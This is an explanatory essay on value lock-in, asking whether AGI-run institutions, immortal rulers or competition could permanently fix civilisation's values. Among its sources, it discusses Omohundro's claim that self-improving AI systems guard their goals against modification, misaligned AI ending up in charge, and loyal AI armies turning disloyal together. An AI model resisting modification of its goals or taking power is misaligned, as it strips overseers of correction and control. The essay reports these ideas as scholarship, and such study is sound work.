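# Could advanced machine intelligence permanently fix the values that govern Earth-originating life?

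## The question and the terms it needs

Value lock-in is a hypothetical event after which a narrow set of values governs a civilisation for an extremely long time, perhaps for as long as the civilisation lasts. Philosophers and AI researchers have written about it since the early 2000s, mostly in connection with possible future machines that could do whatever people can do and run indefinitely. The open question is whether such machines would let somebody decide, more or less permanently, what life from Earth goes on to do.

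Values can last in two ways. They can spread because the people who hold them outcompete the people who don't. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchical political organisation, and that probably moved societies from egalitarian values towards an acceptance of rank without anyone having to decide that hierarchy was good. Values can also last because some agents choose them and keep enforcing them. While Japan was fairly isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took up firearms again, presumably for fear of the well-armed outsiders. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives both examples. Japan's suppression of guns lasted only while the country faced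 little outside competition, and no attempt to fix a society's values has yet been shown to withstand such competition permanently.

### Five pictures of the far future

Life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe five scenarios for intelligent life over that time.

| Picture | The long run | When the outcome is settled | Where its case comes |
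|---|---|---|---|
| A. Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Already | No section of its own; see "How long could a fixed set of values last?" |
| B. Evolution | Life spreads through the stars and evolves rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness | Already | "The case that competition will keep shaping values" |
| C. Convergence | Moral reflection reliably leads to some specific "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Already | "The case that reflection or endless change will decide" |
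| D. Lasting unpredictability | At no point can anyone predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years | Never | "The case that reflection or endless change will decide" |
| E. Stability in one of many shapes | Many features of society can become stable for millions or trillions of years, and early events decide which shape they take | Not yet, but perhaps soon | "The case that values could be fixed permanently" |

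The three argue for E. They think D unlikely, but they allow that someone could reasonably expect the world to end up at A, B or C. These positions are consistent because E is a claim about what people could make stable. Suppose a civilisation could fix any of a thousand value systems, and nearly everyone, after enough thought, picked the same one. Early events would then have had very little influence on the outcome, even though many other value systems could have been made stable. A critic of E can therefore accept that the technology is possible and still deny that early events would determine which values it fixes.

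Picture A also may not settle the values of life from Earth permanently, because they would be open again if another species rebuilt civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of such a rebuilding above 50 per cent if humans died out but most other mammals did not.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Cost matters because a regime would still depend on soldiers if the machines that could replace them cost a hundred times as much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set the bar at roughly human level because they think people understand human-level intelligence better than superintelligence, and they do not believe their arguments need anything stronger. They do not claim that permanence becomes feasible as soon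 as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilising characteristics may take longer to develop.

An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* illustrates the difference with two AI systems that have the same goal. The less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control, because its survival was only a means to that goal. People who ask whether values could become permanent are mostly asking about the final goals of whoever holds power. A final goal can be a procedure, so "Make future decisions democratically" is as much a candidate for permanence as reverence for one particular religion. MacAskill's Forethought essay explicitly includes values that specify how they should themselves be revised.

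A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists two of its powers: it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible and enforced a few background rules would all qualify. A world government limited to Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Bostrom also counts a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures accept basically the same values, because the cultures and their common values then amount to one agency in his broad sense. Picture C would therefore produce a singleton if it were carried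 to its end, even though no one had seized power.

Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented all the major technologies. It matters here because no new plough or printing press could then change which values prosper. MacAskill expects such disruption to ease before that point, as less remains to be invented.

### Lock-in, defined three ways

"Lock-in" is the hardest term to define. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied it to the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This is close to the word's ordinary sense, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't use this definition because it requires specifying who might make the change and what options they have. That is awkward if someone has created powerful agents that dislike certain changes, since those agents may be fully able to make the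 changes but not want to.

Their own definition doesn't mention ability. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. They take the probability to be the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has seen the course of millions of similar civilisations but must still treat the weather and the exact DNA of future humans as chance, so it is neither anyone's personal guess nor fully objective.

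Global value lock-in is the most important case for this question. It occurs when powerful actors, who might previously have adopted many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are unlikely to adopt any outside it. The lock-in need not last forever. One that ended after a billion years, when Earth's descendants met an alien civilisation, would still count.

By this definition, extinction is a lock-in event. So is the departure of many independent groups into different parts of space, if global coordination then becomes permanently impossible, because this locks in disunity. If picture C is true, values could become permanent without any lock-in. An observer who had watched enough civilisations would have known from the start which values would result, so there would be no uncertainty to lose.

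MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows of, but he shifts to another term, persistent path-dependence, because there is no clear point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant". Persistent path-dependence comes in degrees, and he treats lock-in as a large amount of it. An effect qualifies as persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have occurred, if it will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes the expected value of civilisation even in the very distant future. He needed the term to answer the objection that the effects of whatever people do now will wash out, fading until the far future is no different in expectation.

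The two notions are close, but an event can fit one without fitting the other. Suppose an event raises the chance of a good permanent constitution from 30 to 70 per cent, and the only alternative is a bad one. The observer is exactly as uncertain after the event as before it, so nothing has locked in. But the expected value of the future is now much higher, and the event may well meet all of MacAskill's conditions. Conversely, a civilisation could lock in the names of its months without making the future noticeably better or worse.

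The case of a ruler who has outlived every rival and could abolish his laws tomorrow, but never will, helps to show what each definition is good for. On a literal reading of Ord's phrase, the laws are not locked in, because the ruler can change them. For his subjects, though, they are plainly locked in. Ord would probably reject the literal reading, since his list of permanent dystopias includes one whose inhabitants want to live in it. Unwillingness to change must therefore be able to count as an obstacle. But applying his definition then requires predicting what people will want, which is where Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman began. On their definition, the laws are locked in if the observer would think the ruler very unlikely to change his mind.

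MacAskill distrusts definitions of lock-in that require leaving to be impossible, mainly because of cases like this one, which he regards as central examples. He also considers a less predictable dictator, who might later give up power or think hard about his values. This dictator's rise need not narrow the future to one course, but MacAskill would still call it a clear case of path-dependence, because it makes extensive reflection less likely and entrenchment more likely. The amount of lock-in, in the stricter sense, would depend on how much the observer could now rule out.

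The other case is a society that has argued about its values for thousands of years and is now unlikely to change its mind, but would if someone produced a good enough argument. Under Ord's wording this society remains free, which is the more natural conclusion. The probability definition groups it with a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess on everyone, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit is a downside. Persistent path-dependence is not much better at distinguishing the two. It draws attention to whether the effect was for better or worse, but a closed society that reached excellent values by luck might score as well as an open one.

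The probability definition seems right for predicting the far future, because a world that nobody will change has the same history whether or not somebody could have changed it. But calling a world locked in under this definition doesn't imply that it is good or bad. It seems best to use "lock-in" only for the forecast, and to state separately whether the people in charge remain open to argument.

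### Feasible, likely, good

Discussions of lock-in often run together three questions: whether anyone could make values permanent, whether anyone will, and whether anyone should.

*AGI and Lock-in* is almost entirely about feasibility, and its answer is conditional. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution, and gave it the power to defend itself, that institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. This does not mean that the powers would agree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that perhaps almost no humans would want to create an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change. They also raise the opposite worry, that the world's values might settle with little dedicated effort from anyone.

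MacAskill does address likelihood. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This figure is his considered judgement, and he offers no model to support it. A reader could accept the whole feasibility argument and still think the figure is far too high.

Whether permanence would be good depends on what becomes permanent and what can still alter it. Locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The techniques that could lock in bad values might also protect basic human rights, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from locking in later. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such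 as voting or moral reflection. Bostrom also thinks that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. His main worry is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as a bad state does.

The three questions partly depend on one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because this would be compatible with complete stagnation. People who are willing to give up growth and new technology can avoid value change quite easily. So the firmest claim about feasibility concerns a kind of permanence that few would want. If the only workable method threw away 99 per cent of what the universe could be worth, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility.

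### Origins of the idea

Early work already contrasted competition with control. Bostrom introduced the singleton in informal remarks in 2002, and his 2004 essay on the future of human evolution described how competition could push life in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. In his note on singletons, published in a journal in 2006, he proposed that a singleton could prevent this and added that one "might be perpetually stable". Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions (formal statements of what they want) from modification, which gives a reason to expect machines in particular to keep their goals. Shulman examined selection among machine minds that people can copy as easily as software in two works from 2010, the Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the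 values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* and the paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*. He argued that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole, which might override human values but might also solve global coordination problems. On that view, competition could produce a power that then ends competition. In 2012, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note, he added that values could stay the same across a widely scattered space civilisation. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, stated the claim in its present form, that an AGI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently and that they could then largely dictate the future of the accessible universe. MacAskill gave value lock-in a chapter of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and the joint report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman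 followed that October, with Forethought's edition appearing a year later. MacAskill's essay of August 2025 shifted the emphasis from what AGI would make possible to what is likely to happen within the lifetime of people now alive.

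## The case that values could be fixed permanently

The fullest argument that values could become permanent is in the Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. It has three premises, all of which take AGI, though not superintelligence, for granted:

1. People will be able to store very detailed descriptions of values or goals for a very long time, with no loss of information.
2. With enough investment, people will be able to build institutions out of AGI systems that pursue any such values competently and faithfully, with high probability. They would stop only if something outside stopped them, or if the values themselves implied that they should.
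3. If a large majority of the world's powers set up and armed such an institution, it could carry out its agenda for millions of years at least, and perhaps for trillions.

If all three are true, people could make a civilisation stable in many different forms, which is picture E. The variety matters as much as the duration, because if people could stabilise only one sort of value system, early events might decide whether the future was stable but would have little influence over what a stable future was like. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow exceptions for values that count their own permanence as a bad thing, and for values that prescribe ways of making decisions that can't stay stable for long.

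The three researchers consider only technology they would expect well-funded actors who cared about stability to develop, a stricter standard than physical possibility. They think that AI well below human level in some respects might be enough. For convenience they describe AI systems as agents, like employees, because human institutions are already made up of employees. Future AI may contain few distinct individuals, but the researchers think this would only make stability easier, since a founder could still build agents and would also have other tools, some of them more predictable because they do less. They stipulate the agreement among the great powers rather than predicting it.

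The premise about faithful pursuit depends on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that their makers intend. The three authors concede that nobody has solved it, and that people know less about controlling advanced AI systems than about controlling one another. An aligned system, in their sense, must be at least as good at achieving its goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated person, and it may fail only by accident. An aligned security system might overlook a bomb, but it would never deliberately let one go off. This distinction matters because an institution with spare copies of everything important can survive accidents more easily than sabotage by its own staff.

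AGI systems might eventually make better delegates than people do. Most humans will always want some things for themselves, such as survival or status, whereas designers could give an AI system the institution's goal and little else. They could also test it in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts directly. Founders who wanted permanence would also face a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a mind far cleverer than its supervisors. A dominant institution could ban unaligned rivals, so it could use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years on understanding a single system. The AGI's goals wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. A group whose values would otherwise pass imperfectly through a long line of human heirs might well prefer an AGI that mostly shared those values and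 never had to hand over power again.

Only founders who are already dominant and still have time would have these advantages. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if AGI comes into wide use before anyone has solved alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up in charge, and ordinary human politics will not simply continue. That may be right, and it is a reason to doubt that the world will stay as it is, but it doesn't show that people could choose which values last. They also don't discuss whether institutions would be stable after an AI takeover.

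### An AGI-enforced constitution

In a worked example from MacAskill's Forethought essay, a country, company, alliance or world government dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The constitution can be very complex, but the procedure for preserving it is easier to follow with one clause in mind, such as a ban on owning persons.

The dominant power begins by training an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI has to understand hard cases too, such as a debtor who can never work off the debt or a prisoner whose labour the state sells. The drafters would ask how it would treat these people and correct it until its answers matched their own.

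Next the AGI needs the means to enforce what it has learned. It might run the government itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot could obey the constitution directly, consult the AGI when a case was unclear, and stop anyone from building armed machines that don't obey it. After this step, the drafters could no longer repeal the ban on owning persons just by changing their minds. Their own army would keep enforcing it unless they followed an amendment procedure in the constitution.

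The dominant power then stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, in many places, so a fire or an earthquake at one site would destroy only one copy.

The last step is to reload the original AGI, because AI systems that enforce a constitution have to learn about a changing world, and learning alters their weights. Suppose that after two thousand years people can run copies of human minds on computers, and a firm claims to own the copies it paid to make. The AI systems then in use might have come to accept this trade. The institution would start up the original AGI, explain the new technology, and ask how the ban applies. It would also ask the original to check whether the systems in use still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them about the American constitution,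 instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

Without the reloading, nobody would consult the stored copies. But the briefing is a weakness, because the original knows nothing about copied minds and its verdict may depend on how somebody describes them. The institution would need safeguards against a slanted description. "Can an artificial agent keep its goals while it learns?" discusses these safeguards.

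The method could work without world domination. A single country could use it to enforce its own constitution, and the result could be permanent if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to it. Inspectors would need to be able to determine an AI system's goals from its weights, which MacAskill leaves to future advances. He thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily everlasting ones, to avoid the losses from war and economic conflict. So even governments that don't want to rule the world might have a reason to develop the method.

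### Why a stored mind carries more than a text

Constitutions and scriptures already carry values across centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the people who wrote the Bible have more influence on today's world than people who lived before writing. But a text records only a small part of what its writers thought, so nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have said about a moral problem created by a new technology. Later readers have to supply the rest, partly from their own values. A text can therefore survive word for word while the things people do in its name change completely.

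A stored mind could supply the rest. The most direct method would be whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which later generations could question about anything. The three think this could plausibly follow soon after AGI. If it didn't, an artificial mind could serve a similar purpose. It could spend a long time going through edge cases with the founders and learn what they wanted the institution for. It could also keep a huge amount of data about them and use it to predict what they would have thought.

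Consulting a stored mind isn't quite the same as preserving what the founders valued. If asked about copied minds, the founders might have disagreed or had no view, but a stored mind would still give an answer, based partly on the accidents of its training. That difference would presumably matter a great deal to the founders, but it hardly matters for permanence, because an institution that always gets its answers from the same source has stable values whether or not the founders would have recognised them.

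### Why past regimes failed

An obvious objection is that civilisation has always been in flux, so why expect that to stop? MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end. Whether civilisation will also settle depends on what has kept it changing and whether those causes will continue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes of instability in past states, but don't claim that these were the only ones.

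Foreign intervention is the simplest threat to a state's stability. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading, as the American fleet did in Japan. A world government would face no foreign threat, at least on Earth. No such government has ever existed, but the technology to run one is fairly recent, so the three authors don't treat its absence as strong evidence about the future.

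Even a state that nobody invades can change as people age and die. A dead ruler's successor may have different ideas, and in a democracy each generation of voters gradually replaces the one before. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian states. In extracts from a book chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports Caplan's argument that later leaders softened these systems partly because they knew how their countries compared with freer ones. A totalitarian state could keep its future leaders from knowing this only by cutting itself off, and then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face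 this dilemma. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

Leaders' deaths may matter most in the regimes most committed to their values. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, and that cautious opportunists outnumber them after about two generations. He thinks China was amazingly lucky to get Deng so soon, rather than a second Maoist.

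Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed with Caplan about how much difference death makes. *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports both positions. Caplan put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent. Sandberg fitted data on political leaders to a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor such as age changes the risk of losing power at any given time. He found that if authoritarian leaders didn't age, they would stay in power only about four years longer than their average of roughly twelve. A dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, falls as he gets rid of his competitors, and then slowly climbs again, partly because he is getting old. But relatively few dictators die at home in bed, because most are brought down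 by the ambitious people around them.

Caplan and Sandberg conflict less than they seem to, because Sandberg estimated how long dictators keep office, while Caplan asked what changes a regime's ideology, and a coup may replace the ruler without changing the ideology. Caplan's examples are also few and extreme, since Stalin and Mao had long outlasted the early years in which a dictator is most at risk. An average is also a poor guide to rare cases, which could matter most here. If ninety-eight dictators out of a hundred gained nothing from an end to ageing, and the other two gained two centuries each, the average gain would again be four years. Sandberg's model doesn't predict this, but data on rulers who were all subject to ageing can't rule it out.

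Even at face value, his estimate is only limited comfort, because it suggests that disloyal colleagues bring down more dictators than old age does, and a regime could replace those colleagues with AGI systems. These wouldn't age, and an accident or an assassin couldn't destroy them if there were copies in many places. Even without a cure for ageing, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, according to Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. The explanations he examines include better medicine and better strategies for holding on to power.

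New technology can change values too. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press did much to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could stop mattering sooner, because an invention that favours certain values can decide who rules only when the contenders are fairly evenly matched. Once one coalition has a huge lead and as many loyal agents as it wants, no invention is likely to let a powerless faction overtake it. The coalition's agents would also need less persuading than people do. A king's subjects may obey him more readily if their religion justifies his rule, so anything that weakens the religion also weakens the king. AGI systems could have the king's rule as their goal, so they would not need a religion to justify it.

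A gentler institution might aim to keep power, obey the wishes of a human population, and leave that population's beliefs alone. The three researchers acknowledge that if a new technology led people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims, even if it had military superiority. The case for permanence therefore seems strongest for values that don't depend on what people believe, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve democracy this way.

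Rebellion is the last of the four causes. A coup needs soldiers or police who join it or stand aside, and a regime whose forces were all aligned AGI systems would have none. A popular uprising would have to defeat those forces, which is implausible if the regime is strong enough.

All four causes could therefore disappear, but this depends largely on the regime having no serious rival and its AI systems staying loyal. If the systems became disloyal, the regime might be worse off than its human predecessors, because copies of one system may share the same flaw, and disloyalty could appear throughout the army and the civil service at once.

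### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill also describes routes to permanence that don't require a written constitution. In one, the people in power never die. Digital minds don't age, and AGI might speed up medical research enough to end ageing in humans. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him very closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

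This seems less secure than the constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, would presumably each want to be in charge. If Sandberg is right that dictators mostly fall to the dangerous people close to them, such copies would make an especially dangerous inner circle. Human values also shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments, and an immortal ruler might have quite different ones after a thousand years. It might be possible to modify emulated people so that their values drifted less, but Finnveden and colleagues expect that newly designed AI systems would give their makers more control.

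Values could also pass unchanged from one generation to the next. MacAskill expects the vast majority of new beings after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and he thinks parents will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too, once the technology is good enough. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are much more likely to endorse it, because somebody designed them to, than to hate it secretly, as people usually imagine. A regime that knows its citizens will never rebel has no need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, if every family chose children who shared its morals, the mix of morals in society might stop changing without anyone having planned it.

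MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new people who don't simply inherit the views of the old. He takes the idea from the physicist Max Planck, who suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. The evidence for this is mixed, as Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris, since some scientific revolutions have spread through universities without a change of staff. Sandberg still thinks that an end to ageing might do more harm in academia than in dictatorships, and he recommends term limits. Term limits would do little if successors were designed, because each one would think much like its predecessor.

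People may also become able to make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. At present they can change them only crudely, for instance by changing friends, meditating or taking drugs. With a good enough understanding of AI, a digital person could make precise changes to the code or weights that represent those beliefs and preferences, and advances in neuroscience might eventually give biological people similar control. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind, and a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Less extreme people might face strong social pressure to make themselves permanently abhor the views their community rejects.

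Some of these changes would remove the desire to reverse them. For example, a person who chooses to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep obeying, is unlikely to undo that choice later. The main weakness of immortality as a route to permanence is that a ruler who lives forever can still change his mind, and self-modification could remove that weakness. It would be most dangerous in people who also kept power for an extremely long time.

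### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that the parts of their argument about storing information and preventing disruption from outside "seem solid". They are less certain that AI systems can be given the right goals and will then keep them. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it didn't want.

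They are less confident about longer periods, and they consider alien civilisations the most likely thing to disrupt values that had otherwise become permanent. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious estimate, which they regard as fairly robust, is that there is at least a 20 per cent chance that such a society is feasible.

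## The case that competition will keep shaping values

An AGI-enforced constitution is most secure when the institution behind it has no serious rival. Several philosophers and economists doubt that any institution will reach that position in time. If many independent powers keep competing, whichever spreads fastest will eventually hold most of the world, and its values will prevail regardless of what others hoped to preserve. This outcome, picture B, could occur even if every AI system stayed perfectly loyal to its owner.

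### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants must propagate faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will easily meet all three. Systems will vary because armies and companies will want them for different jobs. New systems will resemble old ones because developers adapt existing systems, and reuse designs and data that worked before even when they train from scratch. Some systems will spread faster because customers will prefer them. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals and Microsoft built its replacement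 on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

The case for permanence relied on exact copying, and it might seem that agents who copy themselves exactly can't evolve. But exact copying is just a very good way of meeting the condition of resemblance. The Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population, helps to show why this matters:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

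Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of its successors, W is the average of w across the population, and d is how far the successors' trait differs from the individual's own. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The average, E(w × d), measures changes between an individual and its successors, such as copying errors and deliberate edits. Perfect copying makes that average zero but does not change the covariance. So an institution could keep its values unchanged for a billion years and still lose nearly all its share of the world to a rival that grew faster.

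Immortality would not end competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete.

Digital minds could go through selection much faster than animals. An animal takes months or years to mature, and its genes vary mostly by accident. A copied mind is an adult as soon as it starts running, and a designer (or the mind itself) could edit it on purpose and keep the changes that worked. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. He imagines generations that last minutes or less, so millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime. That is speculation about future hardware, and a generation that needed a long training run would take much longer. But even one generation a year would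 be quick for a large animal.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose two lineages start out equally large, and one grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the other. With continuous growth, the ratio between them after t years is e^(0.001t), which reaches a million to one after roughly 13,800 years. The change would be hard to notice at first, because after one year the faster lineage's share would have risen only from 50 per cent to about 50.025 per cent. If its advantage were a hundred times smaller, it would need about 1.4 million years to reach the same ratio, which is short compared with the billions or trillions of years that life might last in space.

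The calculation assumes that the same lineage always has the advantage. If the advantage switched between lineages every few centuries, the gains would largely cancel out. It also assumes that the slower lineage doesn't copy its rival's methods, and that either both can keep growing or the faster one can take resources from the slower. If the slower lineage could defend its territory with few resources, its share would stop falling once there was nowhere left to expand. The calculation therefore only shows how small an advantage is enough on the assumption that competition continues.

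### A future that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good. The term doesn't cover a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied, because the powerful parties might have agreed to that in advance. It also doesn't cover competition set up for a purpose, such as an election.

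Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than foragers, but there were more of them, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died, or took up farming themselves. The writer Jared Diamond has called the switch to farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

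Farming is good evidence that competition can override even people's interest in their own health. It is weaker evidence that the results last, because the industrial revolution later transformed farming societies too. Stone Age people also had no way to coordinate across continents. Assadi accepts that this limits what we can infer from the case about a civilisation with better technology.

He describes two routes to an evolutionary future. Competition might produce a stable set of advantageous practices, which would then dominate indefinitely because no new technology changed what was advantageous. Or competition might change what the competitors want. Somebody could later end the competition and choose the future deliberately, but the values behind that choice would already be a product of the competition. This is a problem for anyone who plans to let powers compete for now and lock in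 good values afterwards.

### What digital minds might lose

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which competition removes most of what people value, even as life grows more complex. Both involve uploads, or emulated minds.

In the scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then buy arithmetic from a specialist, then language processing, and eventually even decisions about its own life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The resulting society might be immensely rich and contain structures far more intelligent than any human, but have no conscious beings to enjoy it.

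In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious, but love, humour, art and games no longer help anyone compete. The fittest way of life might be endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Assadi, who draws partly on Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, suggests that competing digital minds might evolve to focus better, feel more committed to their work, enjoy it more, or be more afraid of doing it badly. Minds driven by joy might work as well as minds driven by fear, but it would matter a great deal which kind spread.

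Bostrom acknowledges that the most efficient modules might come in bundles roughly the size of a human mind, since a mathematics module might work only with a language module tailored to it. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

Bostrom also considers a more hopeful idea, that useless-looking behaviour often has a use. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and people may dance or write poetry partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. Perhaps future minds would keep art and play for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce. Auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than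 expensive suits. And some displays aren't worth having, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying huge amounts of wealth. These are good reasons not to count on display, but they don't show that consciousness or play would be a handicap. Bostrom himself doesn't claim that either scenario is the default, only that nobody has good grounds to rule them out.

If competition did lead this way by default, Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent it. Stopping dangerous types from arising wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could and give up leisure to get ahead. A single country could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious, playful minds, but it would then produce less than countries that didn't, and selection would continue between countries. The country might foresee this and abandon the policy early. A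 singleton would have no outside competitors, so producing less wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. This brings Bostrom's argument back to lock-in, because the only way he finds to avoid picture B is a power stable enough to bring about picture E.

### Why the present is a poor guide

People today do many things that don't seem to help them compete. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and could make them richer. Religions and constitutions also survive for centuries without obviously being the most advantageous ones available. These cases suggest that competition leaves much room for choice, but Assadi gives two reasons why modern experience may be misleading.

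People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can keep up practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person can't rise forever, and population growth might then push it back down to subsistence. People close to subsistence can't keep up many such practices.

Bostrom explains why population growth hasn't already had this effect. Most people want sex and perhaps a few children, rather than as many descendants as possible, and children take about fifteen years to mature. He describes humans as being in evolutionary disequilibrium, because their desires aren't suited to maximising offspring under modern conditions. Some groups already differ. Hutterites, members of an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman. Uploads wouldn't have to wait for their children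 to grow up, and Bostrom thinks their population might double in days or less. Even if it doubled only once a week, a single upload would have more than a billion copies after thirty weeks. A government that guaranteed every copy an income and didn't limit copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem, because the speed of light limits how quickly a civilisation can reach new resources.

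Assadi's other reason is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to finish. An institution that suits one level of technology may be out of date before it has displaced its rivals. If technology stopped changing, the same institutions could compete under the same conditions for thousands of years. Technological maturity would therefore make an established world power safer from disruption, but if no such power existed, selection would have the time it now lacks.

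A worldwide limit on copying could prevent the return to subsistence. But it would have to bind everyone able to make copies, so it would require much the same coordination that Bostrom thinks only a singleton can provide.

### Colonists at the frontier

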